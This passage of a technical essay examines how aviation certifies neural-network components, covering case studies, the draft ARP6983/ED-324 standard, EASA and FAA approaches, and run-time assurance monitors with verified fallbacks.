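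Fixed logic can also handle a rare emergency. On 20 December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, and Garmin's Autoland took over and landed it near Denver. Autoland can choose an airport, fly there, announce the flight's plans by radio and land without a pilot's help. Garmin described this as the first use of Autoland from start to finish in a real emergency. The operator said both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, and chose to leave the system on.

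The landing is good evidence for automation, but it is weak evidence about events that designers didn't consider, because Garmin designed Autoland for this kind of rare emergency. Autoland doesn't need to diagnose why a pilot can't fly, so it could help after a heart attack, carbon monoxide poisoning or something that nobody at Garmin ever discussed. Hazard analysis can cover unnamed causes in the same way. Autoland still needs a flyable aircraft and a suitable runway within reach.

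### The pilot as the response to unlisted events

An important objection to using the safety record as evidence about software is that the record comes from aircraft with pilots. If an instrument fails in an unfamiliar way, a pilot can ignore it, improvise or land early, even without a written procedure for the fault.

According to the National Research Council, air safety regulation is based on the assumption that the system's intelligence resides entirely in people, mainly pilots and controllers, and it makes the pilot solely responsible for how the automation on board is used. Assessors could therefore approve the aircraft and the crew separately. The committee quotes an FAA working group's finding that pilots frequently mitigate risks and that "the aviation system is designed to rely on that mitigation". Software that takes over the pilot's decisions would also have to mitigate these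 risks, a task that approval of the aircraft has never had to cover.

The accident record can't show how much of this work pilots do. Suppose that events beyond the software's abilities occur at a rate u per flight-hour, that pilots rescue a fraction r of them, and that pilots cause other accidents at a rate e. Then

accident rate = u(1 − r) + e.

Two imaginary fleets can have the same accident rate for different reasons. Suppose e is 10⁻⁷ in both. In the first fleet, u is 10⁻⁵ and pilots rescue 99.9% of these events. In the second, u is 10⁻⁸ and pilots rescue none. Both fleets have 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, but removing the pilots without improving the software would make the first about 90 times more dangerous and the second about 11 times safer.

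Accidents and incidents provide evidence for both effects. The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight saved an aircraft that its software was endangering. In Warsaw, the investigators blamed the crew's decisions, and at Überlingen the Tupolev crew overrode a correct TCAS advisory. The BFU argued that pilots in that situation have no better basis for a decision than TCAS gives them, so it wanted them to have less discretion. On the JetBlue flight, according to the BEA, the autopilot corrected the dive.

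Designers who rely on pilots must also make assumptions about them. Boeing assumed that pilots would diagnose the problem quickly, and TCAS's designers assumed that pilots would follow its instructions. The National Research Council warns that people can come to depend on automation, lose practice at flying by hand and hesitate to take over even when the automation is clearly faulty. Pilots who rarely need to intervene may therefore be less ready for an event that designers did not consider.

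### What accidents can show about learned components

The accidents in this section became well known because something went wrong, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Suppose 1,000 flights have sensor faults that the designers didn't list, and 999 land normally. If investigators write a full report only on the remaining flight, a reader of accident reports will see a design that failed every time it had such a fault. Monitoring programmes, like the one that found the TCAS reversal problem, avoid some of this bias because they also record encounters that end safely.

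The gap in the filter was easy to see once the ATSB had described two spikes 1.2 seconds apart, but in 1992 that pattern was one of a huge number of possible patterns, most of them harmless. The designers missed it, but the accident does not show that a reasonable team would have found it.

All the software in these accidents had fixed, hand-written logic, so the accidents show that software can fail outside its designers' assumptions without learning or randomness. They cannot show whether a learned component would have done better or worse. A network trained on thousands of recorded landings might have recognised the one-sided touchdown in Warsaw, or it might have learned the same rule the engineers wrote, because nearly every landing in the data fitted it. Comparing the two kinds of system would require running both in the same conditions and counting successes as well as failures.

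The investigations suggest that learned components may be harder to correct after an accident. The ATSB could identify the 1.2-second rule, and Airbus could replace it and explain why the new version was immune. With a neural network, investigators might reproduce the failure without finding any single rule to change, and retraining could alter the network's behaviour in other situations.

Conventional equipment can present the same difficulty. The ATSB never established exactly why the Qantas unit mixed up its labels, so the manufacturer had little scope to redesign the unit to prevent the fault. The manufacturer instead agreed to improve the unit's self-tests to make them more likely to detect the fault if it recurred.

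## Applying existing standards to learned components, and the rules now being drafted

Three research teams have each worked through some or all of the certification objectives for a small learned component to find where the objectives don't fit. One component reads airport signs, another identifies lights connected to an aircraft's computers, and the third helps keep an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown. All three use frozen neural networks, so none of the difficulties below comes from learning in service.

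### A sign reader at level D

*Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, describes a hypothetical system for taxiing aircraft. A neural network finds signs in camera images, and ordinary text-recognition software reads them. The paper grades three possible uses of the network. Reading signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them is level D. Warning the crew about a "do not enter" sign, and braking if they don't react, is level C. Giving a pilotless aircraft its position is level B or A.

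The team tried to satisfy only level D, for which they list eleven development and verification objectives in DO-178C.

| Objectives | What the team did |
|---|---|
| Write high-level requirements | Wrote requirements for the network and counted the training images as part of them |
| Pass derived requirements to the safety assessment | Labelled every requirement as derived, but carried out no formal safety assessment |
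| Show that requirements are accurate, comply with system requirements and trace to them (three objectives) | Reviewed requirements and images, and used one set of requirements for both system and software |
| Show that the code meets its requirements and copes with abnormal inputs (two objectives) | Tested the network on a PC |
| Cover every requirement with tests | Sorted the test images by requirement and reviewed them |
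| Develop an architecture, load the code and check it on the target computer (three objectives) | Left these out, as no different from conventional software or unnecessary for a single network |

Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that a learned component can meet all the level D objectives. That seems reasonable, since the three objectives they left out pose no obvious problem for a network. But level D requires little, and their tests were correspondingly light.

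The network had to detect at least 95% of signs in normal light and clear visibility, a figure the team picked arbitrarily. They used 500 images from a flight simulator, 30% of them for testing, and about 50 real frames from YouTube videos of taxiing aircraft. The network scored above 99% on the combined test set. Even if it had read all 50 real frames correctly, and the frames were independent trials, the 3/n calculation would support a detection rate above only about 94%, just short of the requirement, so the result depends heavily on the simulator. The team say they used the real frames to demonstrate the method, not to test exhaustively.

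In the test for poor visibility, the network passed if it read the sign correctly or reported no sign, so a network that detected no signs in fog would pass. That is acceptable for a system that reads signs aloud as a convenience, but for the version that brakes at a "do not enter" sign, missing the sign in fog is one of the failures that matter most.

At level C and above, DO-178C also requires structural coverage and checks on low-level requirements, and the team could not see how a network would satisfy either in the usual way. They were evaluating several substitutes, including coverage measures designed for networks, simulated scenarios, and an alarm for inputs that drive the network's units outside their normal ranges. They also suggested using dissimilar redundant components to lower the network's own level from C to D.

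### Tracing requirements to data

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence in 2019. It began with a statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which assesses whether current standards are compatible with how developers build machine-learning systems.

The committee summarised those concerns in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to the FAA. People design conventional software so that others can understand it, but in machine learning, data drives the design. People can't directly understand a complex model, and they can't trace the low-level design produced by training back to the function it serves.

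Even a small network has this problem. The runway-alignment network described below receives an image of 8 by 16 pixels and outputs the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. If its first layer only holds the pixels, the network has about 2,300 weights and biases. An inspector could read them all in a day without finding any that implement the requirement to compute the angle, because training adjusted them together to reduce the total error.

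All three teams therefore connect requirements to the training data instead of the weights. Dmitriev's team treats the data as part of the high-level requirements, while the lighting study treats it as the low-level requirements. The choice matters because DO-178C requires assurance of low-level requirements at level C and above, but not at level D. Either way, a gap remains between the data and what the network learns from it.

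Counting data as requirements also makes omissions harder to notice. If a written requirement is that the system must recognise signs in clear visibility, a reviewer can ask whether that includes a sign half covered in snow. If the requirement is a folder of 500 images and none contains snow, the reviewer can check every image and trace each to a written requirement without noticing the omission.

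### A lighting system at levels D and A

Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, built a system called ADIMA and ran it on real avionics hardware. ADIMA identifies what is connected to each socket of a computing platform that several aircraft functions share. It passes a series of currents through the connected device, records the voltages, and compares the resulting curve with those of LEDs in four colours.

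ADIMA uses two networks. The first, an autoencoder, compresses the curve and then reconstructs it. If the reconstruction error is large, the curve is unlike the training data, and the system rejects the device. Otherwise, the second network, a classifier, identifies the colour. The team considered two uses, cabin lighting at level D and emergency lighting at level A. Mistaking some other device for a light could start a fire.

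The classifier scored perfectly on its training and validation data, but it misidentified every motor and every empty socket, mostly with 100% confidence, because its only possible outputs were LED colours. It classified 83.3% of artificially aged LEDs correctly. The autoencoder rejected the motors and empty sockets, so the two networks together were much safer than the classifier alone.

The team then found that their temperature tests included a different type of green LED, whose curve resembled that of a blue one. The autoencoder, which was meant to flag unfamiliar inputs, accepted it and could not have caught it, because it looked like an ordinary blue LED. This was an unconsidered event in a laboratory, and it was harmless because a wrong colour has no safety effect.

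Luettig and colleagues compared their work with EASA's 2024 draft guidance and listed 13 objectives they had not covered. Seven of these don't apply at level D, and most of the others concern plans and procedures that the team had left out of the project. Some objectives for higher levels require independent staff, whom the team didn't have. The team excluded further objectives on ethics, explanation and human factors because the crew never interacts with the system.

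One objective the team did not cover requires the developer to confirm that the operational design domain and the data are appropriate. Meeting it is a technical problem that more staff would not solve. The team knew how to keep test data separate from training data, but had no reliable way to decide how much data was enough to represent the whole domain. They had measured the effects of temperature and cable length, and still encountered a type of LED that wasn't in their data.

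### Overarching Properties

An applicant can also propose a different kind of evidence. The FAA and NASA are considering the Overarching Properties as the basis for an alternative to the usual objectives, especially for software that existing standards don't fit. A product must have three properties:

- Intent means that the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what people want.
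- Correctness means that the implementation follows the defined behaviour under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity means that any part of the implementation not required by the defined behaviour has no unacceptable impact.

The applicant writes an argument for each property and supplies evidence for its premises. This allows new methods, but the authority has to accept the approach first, and the applicant can't be sure it will.

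Luettig's team wrote such an argument for the emergency lights and marked its defeaters, or reasons to doubt that the conclusion follows. They could not show that their list of operating conditions was complete, that the data represented those conditions, or that they had thought of every other device someone might plug in. They also had no accepted way to measure whether they had tested enough, and could not be sure they had found every source of unintended behaviour. Developers of conventional software face some of these doubts too, but DO-178C doesn't require them to write the doubts down.

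*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a GE study for the FAA, goes further. It considers a hypothetical aircraft with cameras on its nose and both wings. Each camera feeds a separate unit containing an input filter and a network. The flight management system combines the three estimates of position and angle, and the autopilot steers. The study assumes level A because a failure during landing could be catastrophic, whether or not a person could override the system.

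They used existing networks trained on images of one simulated aircraft at one simulated runway. The figures below are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| Network trained on | Tested on morning images | Tested on night images |
|---|---|---|
| Morning images | 2.3 | 103.4 |
| Night images | 69.6 | 21.6 |
| All conditions | 3.2 | 15.7 |

Training on all the data helped a great deal, but the error at night was still about five times the error in the morning. A developer could submit better figures by restricting the operating domain to daylight, without improving the network.

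To argue for innocuity, developers must identify every failure condition of the network component and mitigate it, either within the component or in the equipment that uses its output. Paul and colleagues expect the foreseeable conditions to be unbounded for most practical purposes, so the network may always receive an ordinary input unlike its training examples and produce a wrong output. They also acknowledge that it is hard to prove that developers have identified every failure condition of a nondeterministic system in the real world.

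Their solution is to list the effect instead of the causes. "The network reports a wrong position" is a single failure condition, whatever the cause, much as "loss of altitude data" covers causes that nobody named. The list can then be complete even if nobody can list every possible cause. I think this is the best answer in the case studies to the problem of an incomplete list of events.

It still requires the rest of the system to detect a wrong position. The team's example requirement says that the flight management system must announce a failure if all three units disagree for ten consecutive cycles, but it doesn't cover three units that agree on the wrong answer. If the units run the same network, a strip of fresh tar that resembles a centre line could cause the same error in all three, just as separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Paul and colleagues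 offer the redundancy only as a simple illustration and say that other methods are possible.

The study provides a template for the argument but not the evidence needed to complete it. It leaves open how to define an abnormal image, estimate a network's failure probability, test whether a data set is representative, and detect a wrong answer during operation. The emergency-lighting team had faced several of the same questions with a network that takes one electrical curve as input.

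### The industry draft

The committee that wrote the statement of concerns has spent several years on a standard to address them, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. Draft 7, which the committee presented in August 2025, covers air traffic management and both crewed and uncrewed aircraft. It applies to models that learn from labelled examples and don't change in service, but only in components that the safety assessment assigns to level C or lower.

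The draft groups one or more models and the data processing they need into a "machine learning constituent" that developers assess as a unit. Requirements for performance and data quality come from the system level, and developers must meet more objectives as the possible harm increases. Existing standards still cover everything outside the constituent.

SAE International and EUROCAE also state that a deployed model is software and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. That fits a frozen model, which need not behave randomly when it runs, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page on the same committee's work says that AI has "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". The two statements are compatible only if the second refers to unpredictability, the loosest of the three senses of "non-deterministic".

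The same presentation treats a machine-learning system as safe if it performs above a threshold, even if it makes some errors. Aviation has precedents for this. Luettig and colleagues describe one method of approving automatic landing equipment that requires at least 46 successful approaches. A system that succeeded only 95% of the time would have about a 9% chance of completing 46 in a row. Engineers know which quantities to vary in those trials, such as wind, weight and balance, but nobody has an equally short list for a network that processes camera images.

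Issue 1 is behind schedule. A first ballot in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In October 2026 EUROCAE still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The scope still appears to be limited to frozen models trained on labelled examples, since a glossary by The Air Current also includes that limit and EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027. The level C limit could still change before publication.

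In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Developers can freeze the result after training, as they can with any other model. The committee intends to add reinforcement learning in Issue 2, but this wouldn't necessarily allow aircraft to learn in service.

Draft 7 also leaves out security. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Securing Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2024) had objected that standards work covered accidental errors but not deliberate attacks, and called for the first issue to include protection against them. The committee approved a security subgroup in July 2025, and its assessment will be a separate report. An attacker can search for the rare inputs on which a network fails, so a failure rate measured on ordinary inputs is weak evidence about this risk.

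### EASA and the FAA

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the rules set general standards on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its replies. A second proposal will adapt the general standards to specific areas of aviation.

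EASA's guidance is further along than its rules. In June 2026 the agency released a draft third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (programs that reason with explicit rules). The draft also discusses "advanced automation", in which the person responsible may be remote or not present at all (EASA, 2026). EASA took comments until 12 August. The draft explores future requirements, and following it is not yet enough to obtain approval.

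EASA classifies systems by how much people are involved. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with one, and Level 3 is advanced automation. These levels are separate from development assurance levels. Luettig's team placed their lights at Level 3 because the crew doesn't interact with the system, even though the cabin version could do little harm. The hypothetical runway-alignment system could be Level 2 or 3, and a failure could be catastrophic in either case.

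The FAA distinguishes learned AI, in which the model is frozen, from learning AI, which is adaptive. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning says assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The FAA has chosen to work with individual applicants before writing general guidance, while EASA has written guidance in stages, starting with systems that leave most decisions to people.

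Neither approach has yet made it easy to change a model after approval. Luettig and colleagues note that any software update triggers recertification, which is slow and expensive, while machine-learning developers expect to retrain their models as conditions change. They want standards to include a process for continuous recertification. They also warn about data drift, in which the world gradually departs from the training data. Even a frozen model may become less accurate as this happens, so an authority that controls software changes also needs a way to learn about changes in the world.

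### What authorities have approved

In November 2024, Luettig and colleagues wrote that commercial aircraft had no AI components, even in their entertainment systems. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the Swiss company Daedalean expected approval by early 2025 for a camera system that helps the pilot of a small aircraft spot traffic. At the 2025 Paris Airshow, Daedalean's Bas Gouverneur told Scerri that the company had developed a certification method with EASA and the FAA, which falls short of having an approved product.

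The first clear approval came from Brazil, where the aviation authority, ANAC, announced a special condition on 29 December 2025 for a system on an Embraer aircraft. The system warns pilots if they may not be able to stop before the end of the runway, but it can't brake or otherwise control the aircraft. It uses frozen neural networks, which Embraer chose because they calculate quickly and need little memory.

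EASA has since approved a runway-overrun warning system for Embraer's E2 airliners (AIN, *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA*, 2026), which ANAC had certified earlier in 2026 (Air Data News, *EASA approves runway overrun warning system for Embraer E2 jets*). This is probably the system covered by the special condition, although ANAC's announcement does not name the aircraft model and neither article mentions neural networks. This interpretation is consistent with Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, which had named runway-overrun warnings as a likely first AI application for EASA, followed by traffic detection.

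At least one authority has approved a learned component for an airliner, in an advisory role. This disproves the broad claim that nobody can certify a neural network for an aircraft. It doesn't test the harder claims, because the network is frozen and has one narrow job, and the pilots can land without it.

### Freeze, bound and limit

The Brazilian approval and Draft 7 follow much the same strategy. Developers freeze the model, define the conditions in which it may operate, and use it only where a failure would do limited harm. One could read this as an attempt to restore the closed world that learned components threatened.

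That reading is right for freezing, because freezing keeps earlier proofs and test results valid. Bounding the domain is weaker, because the boundary consists of conditions that somebody listed. The Overarching Properties have the same limitation. Paul and colleagues define foreseeable conditions as including "all known normal and abnormal conditions", and the second type of green LED was not a known condition before it appeared.

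I think limiting the component's criticality is the most honest part of the strategy because, unlike the other parts, it doesn't depend on the list being complete. Designers accept that the component will sometimes meet an unlisted event and fail, and they try to ensure that the aircraft survives.

It also makes evidence from service more useful. A fleet of 500 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about ten weeks to accumulate the 300,000 failure-free hours needed to support the level C guideline, and 2,000 years to accumulate the hours needed for level A. Authorities can therefore discover a mistake about a level C component early enough to correct it.

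This supports the committee's claim that its draft is a proportionate and cautious first step. Aviation has little experience with learned components and can't gain much without flying some. Warnings and conveniences seem a sensible place to start. But the ten-week figure holds only if somebody notices each failure. A runway-overrun warning is rarely needed, so thousands of landings without one are little evidence that it would sound when it should. Ten weeks of summer flying also provide little evidence of how a component performs in icy conditions.

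The main objection is that the draft excludes many of the functions people want machine learning for. The case studies give some idea of how many.

| Function | Level in the study | Within Draft 7's level limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Read airport signs aloud | D | Yes |
| Warn about a sign and brake | C | Yes |
| Guide an aircraft without a pilot while taxiing | B or A | No |
| Identify cabin lights | D | Yes |
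| Identify emergency lights | A | No |
| Align an aircraft with the runway after touchdown | A | No |

All the functions that replace a pilot's judgement are above the limit. (The lighting system might also fall outside the draft at level D, because an autoencoder learns to reproduce its inputs and doesn't need labels.) Narrow domains cause a similar problem. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer give perception in poor visibility as an example of a task conventional engineering can't readily solve. The sign reader's requirements covered only clear visibility, when the pilot could read the signs anyway.

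Defenders can reply that the limit applies to the component, not the whole function. Aviation standards sometimes let engineers build a function with a high assurance level from parts with lower ones, provided that the parts fail independently or one part protects against another's failure, so a level C network could contribute to a more critical task. Luettig and colleagues question whether this works for machine learning, since nobody has shown how to make two networks fail independently or how to detect reliably when one has stopped performing. The reply therefore partly answers the objection only if engineers can build the protecting part without machine learning.

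Draft 7 excludes functions that adapt in flight, such as a network that learns to control a damaged aircraft, like the one NASA tested on the F-15. Such a network is probably also excluded because of its criticality. The committee describes its approach as incremental, but the next step it has announced adds training methods such as reinforcement learning. Learning in service does not appear as a later step in the committee's published plans or in EASA's announcement of the new concept paper.

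Developers can still seek approval for systems the draft leaves out. A simple adaptive law, like the one-line roll controller described earlier, may not count as machine learning, and its developers can still go through DO-178C objective by objective, as the FAA's 2016 study did. Developers of a network that learns in flight can propose their own method to an authority, but like the developers Jacklin spoke to in 2008, they would have no agreed standard for how much evidence is enough.

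## Monitors with a verified fallback

Engineers can also use an unproven network for critical work if a simpler, verified part of the aircraft limits the harm the network can do. This is called run-time assurance. A monitor checks the aircraft during flight, and if the network is about to take the aircraft somewhere unsafe, a verified fallback takes control.

A monitor with a verified fallback can reduce the testing needed to support a very low accident rate. Suppose a network issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 flight-hours, and the monitor and fallback together fail to handle one such command in a million. The accident rate is then 10⁻⁹ per hour. Showing that rate directly by testing would take 3 billion failure-free hours, but 3 million failure-free trials of the monitor and fallback in a simulator would support the one-in-a-million figure. The trials must resemble the dangerous situations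 that the network creates in service.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design, Simplex, has four parts: a complex function, a monitor, a switch and a fallback. The complex function is whatever engineers can't verify, such as a neural network. In each control cycle, perhaps ten times a second, the parts work as follows:

1. The complex function proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the command would take the aircraft before the next check, and whether the fallback could still keep it safe from there.
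3. If it could, the switch passes the command to the flight controls.
4. If it couldn't, the switch sends the fallback's command instead.

Some designs return control to the complex function as soon as the danger has passed, while others wait for a stated release condition.

The monitor has to act before the aircraft breaks a safety limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no brake can save it. Call the states that break no safety limit C, and the states from which the fallback can keep the aircraft inside C from then on S. The design is safe if

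every state in which the switch may occur is in S.

While the aircraft is in S, the monitor accepts only commands that keep it in S. When the monitor rejects a command, the fallback takes over from a state in S and, by the definition of S, keeps the aircraft inside C.

This argument doesn't depend on how the complex function chooses its commands. The function may be random, and it may learn in service, although such learning invalidates most other evidence. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers needn't repeat the verification when they change the complex function, but that run-time assurance doesn't remove the need for some confidence in it. If the network above deteriorated to one dangerous command per hour, the same protection would allow 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour, a thousand times the allowed rate.

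For a complicated aircraft, engineers may be unable to calculate S in advance. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback on board, a few seconds ahead, and check that it ends in a state known to be safe. A drone's fallback might end in a hover, while an aeroplane's might end in a circle through clear airspace because it can't stop in the air.

### What ASTM F3269 asks for

ASTM F3269 is an industry standard for bounding the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft that contain complex functions. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes the 2021 edition and its predecessor as the first certification recommendations for run-time assurance.

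*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the 2017 edition of the standard, under which developers monitor the complex function to detect unintended behaviour and prevent it from affecting the flight. The goal is for the FAA to let a manufacturer keep changing the complex function without recertifying the vehicle, provided the monitors are built to the standard. That would remove much of the cost of retraining a frozen model.

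Cofer lists four things that a monitor can check:

- The network's inputs, for conditions in which it is known to perform poorly.
- Its internal activity, for patterns linked to mistakes.
- Its outputs, for values that are out of bounds or inconsistent.
- The aircraft itself, for a position or speed close to a safety limit.

Checking the aircraft requires the least knowledge of the network. If the aircraft drifts towards the edge of a runway, the monitor can respond without identifying the cause.

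### A boundary and a tailwind

Suppose an aircraft flies at 60 m/s towards a boundary that it must not cross. The monitor takes 0.5 seconds to detect the danger, and the fallback is a turn that takes 3 seconds. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the aircraft approaches the boundary at full speed until the turn is complete. The monitor then needs a margin of

60 × (0.5 + 3) = 210 metres.

With a 10 m/s tailwind that the designers left out of their model, the aircraft approaches at 70 m/s and needs 245 metres. The monitor still starts to respond at 210 metres, so the aircraft overshoots the boundary by 35 metres, even though every part has worked as specified.

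The monitor therefore has its own closed-world assumption, that no wind pushes the aircraft towards the boundary. This is a much smaller assumption than one about every image a camera network might receive. The calculation depends on the approach speed, detection time and turning time, all of which engineers can measure. Allowing for tailwinds of up to 15 m/s and position errors of up to 20 metres increases the margin to 282.5 metres, which takes another 72.5 metres of usable airspace from the operator.

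A better monitor would measure ground speed, which already includes the effect of a steady wind. Only a change in the wind after the measurement would then matter. A gust that adds 10 m/s throughout the turn would carry the aircraft 30 metres further.

### Flight tests with a pilot as the complex function

The complex function can be a person, such as the pilot of a fighter aircraft equipped with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. It predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain, and if it detects an imminent crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

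Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue by Auto GCAS in May 2016, less than two years after the system entered service on the F-16. A student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As the instructor made a third call for the student to recover, Auto GCAS took over and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

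The rescue is strong evidence that the idea can work in an emergency, but one success isn't enough to estimate a failure rate or a false-alarm rate. Ground avoidance is also a favourable case, because the terrain is fixed and pulling up is usually the right response.

Switching abruptly to a fallback can be unpleasant for a pilot who is still conscious. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler design on the X-62A, which had earlier flown machine-learning agents with safety pilots aboard. Their system, Guardrails, repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn at once. It finds the smallest margin h along the predicted path and blends the two commands:

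command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command, where λ = e^(−βh).

The constant β sets how early the fallback begins to take over. For example, if β is chosen so that λ is 0.5 at a margin of 100 metres, λ is about 0.03 at 500 metres and 1 at the boundary, where the fallback has full control.

In September 2024, Guardrails completed all 14 test points over five flights. It stopped pilots who tried to break through altitude limits and a geofence (a boundary around permitted airspace). In one test it kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. If the 14 points were independent random trials, they would only support a success rate above about 81%. They are better read as evidence that the design works on a full-sized jet.

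The tests also revealed differences between the model and the aircraft. The load on the aircraft briefly exceeded its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g, because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than in the model. When the pilot kept pushing against the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed as control shifted between pilot and fallback. Guardrails also began to intervene relatively far from the floor. Its model of the aircraft leaves out wind, as the boundary calculation did, so its mathematical guarantee doesn't cover gusts.

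### Tests with deliberately bad networks

Collins Aerospace and Boeing applied the same idea to a learned component in DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. A network used camera images to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a runway or taxiway, and a conventional controller steered. Cofer describes four monitors:

| Monitor | What it uses | Role |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Satellite-based velocity, added up over time | Preferred estimate of position |
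| Computer vision | Conventional detection of lines and edges | Used if GPS fails or is less accurate |
| Inertial | Measured acceleration, added up over time | Used if both of the others are unavailable |
| Confidence | How closely the image resembles the training data | Helps decide when to resume after an intervention |

A selector picks the position estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then commands normal taxiing, a lower speed or a halt, depending on where the aircraft is and where it would stop. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids some unnecessary halts on the runway. The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness.

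The researchers deliberately tested the system with badly trained networks. They trained one on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This is the right kind of test, because the architecture is supposed to keep the aircraft safe even when the network fails. But the researchers chose the defects, and Cofer reports examples instead of a success rate.

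A later demonstration tested collision avoidance instead of taxiing, using a test aircraft and a second aircraft acting as the intruder. A neural network and a conventional backup planner each proposed a route. The monitoring software predicted the intruder's path and the test aircraft's path under each route, checked whether the two aircraft would stay well clear, and selected a route. The test cases in Cofer's account included several encounter geometries, a moving storm cell and an intentionally defective network.

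A monitor like this could catch the Boeing network's failure to turn away from an oncoming aircraft, even if nobody had found the flaw beforehand. It would predict that the two paths come too close. That prediction needs assumptions about the intruder, and Cofer states the safety goal as keeping the required separation "given assumptions about traffic behavior".

### Safety nets for known mistakes

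If a network has few enough possible inputs, developers can also list its mistakes before flight. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for simplified versions of ACAS X. They trained networks to reproduce its large advisory table, ran them on every entry, and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong. In use, the software checks these corrections first and uses the network's answer only if the input isn't among them.

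| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Networks correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Approximate number of corrections | 7,500 | 814,000 |
| Memory for networks and corrections | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

A plain table for ACAS X would need at least 4 GiB, but some current flight computers have 512 MB. The list of corrections takes up over 99% of the vertical system's memory. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the total to about 20 MiB.

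The software assumes the network is right on any input missing from the list. This is almost exactly Reiter's closed-world rule, and it is justified here because the researchers checked every input on the grid. Their purpose was to check the networks against a finite table, so they tested them on their training data, which would normally be a serious flaw.

The guarantee applies only at the grid points. In flight, the software rounds each measurement to the nearest stored value. The horizontal system has 41 values for the intruder's bearing, so if they are evenly spaced, rounding can change a bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. The original tables interpolate between entries, so the software and the tables may give different advice between grid points. The horizontal system also assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, so an intruder at 250 feet per second isn't on the grid. Covering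 the full range of conditions would take about 1.2 billion states for each part of the system.

"Correct" here means that the advice agrees with the table. If the table contains advice to level off into an intruder's path, as an early version of ACAS X did, the safety net will preserve that advice.

### Proving the monitor's code

Engineers who rely on a monitor because it is simple enough to verify still have to verify it. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) addresses one part of that task. NASA engineers write monitors in a specialised language called Copilot, and a compiler translates them into C, a language widely used in embedded software. A tool called CopilotVerifier then proves that the C program and the Copilot specification raise the same alarms, with the same data, for every possible sequence of inputs.

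The tool first proves that both programs start in matching states. It then proves that if their states match before a time step and they receive the same input, they raise the same alarms and their states still match afterwards. The programs therefore raise the same alarms at every step, as long as they receive the same inputs.

The work exposed bugs in Copilot, including memory errors and incorrect C code. In one case, a function that should return 0 for an input of 0 returned 1. The developers have fixed these bugs. NASA has also flown verified monitors on drones, where they warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal.

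The proof still relies on trusting a standard compiler, Clang, and a mathematical model of the code it produces. CopilotVerifier usually checks that both programs do the same decimal arithmetic in the same order, without examining the effects of rounding. It also assumes that the code that responds to an alarm, which users must supply, behaves properly.

Scott and colleagues treat it as a separate problem whether the specification is the right one. One of their examples monitors whether a drone is well clear of another aircraft. If s is the intruder's relative horizontal position and v its relative velocity, the time to closest approach is

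t = −(s · v)/(v · v).

For an intruder 3,000 metres ahead and closing at 150 m/s, the formula gives 20 seconds. It assumes that both aircraft fly straight at constant speed. The tool can prove that the C code evaluates the formula correctly, but the prediction will still be wrong if the intruder turns towards the drone.

### Sensors that mislead both parts

A monitor can't correct a false measurement if it relies on the same measurement as the network. Suppose a GPS error makes the aircraft in the boundary example appear 100 metres further from the boundary than it is. The network continues because there seems to be plenty of room, and the monitor doesn't intervene in time because it uses the same false position. The aircraft crosses the boundary by 100 metres, even with no wind.

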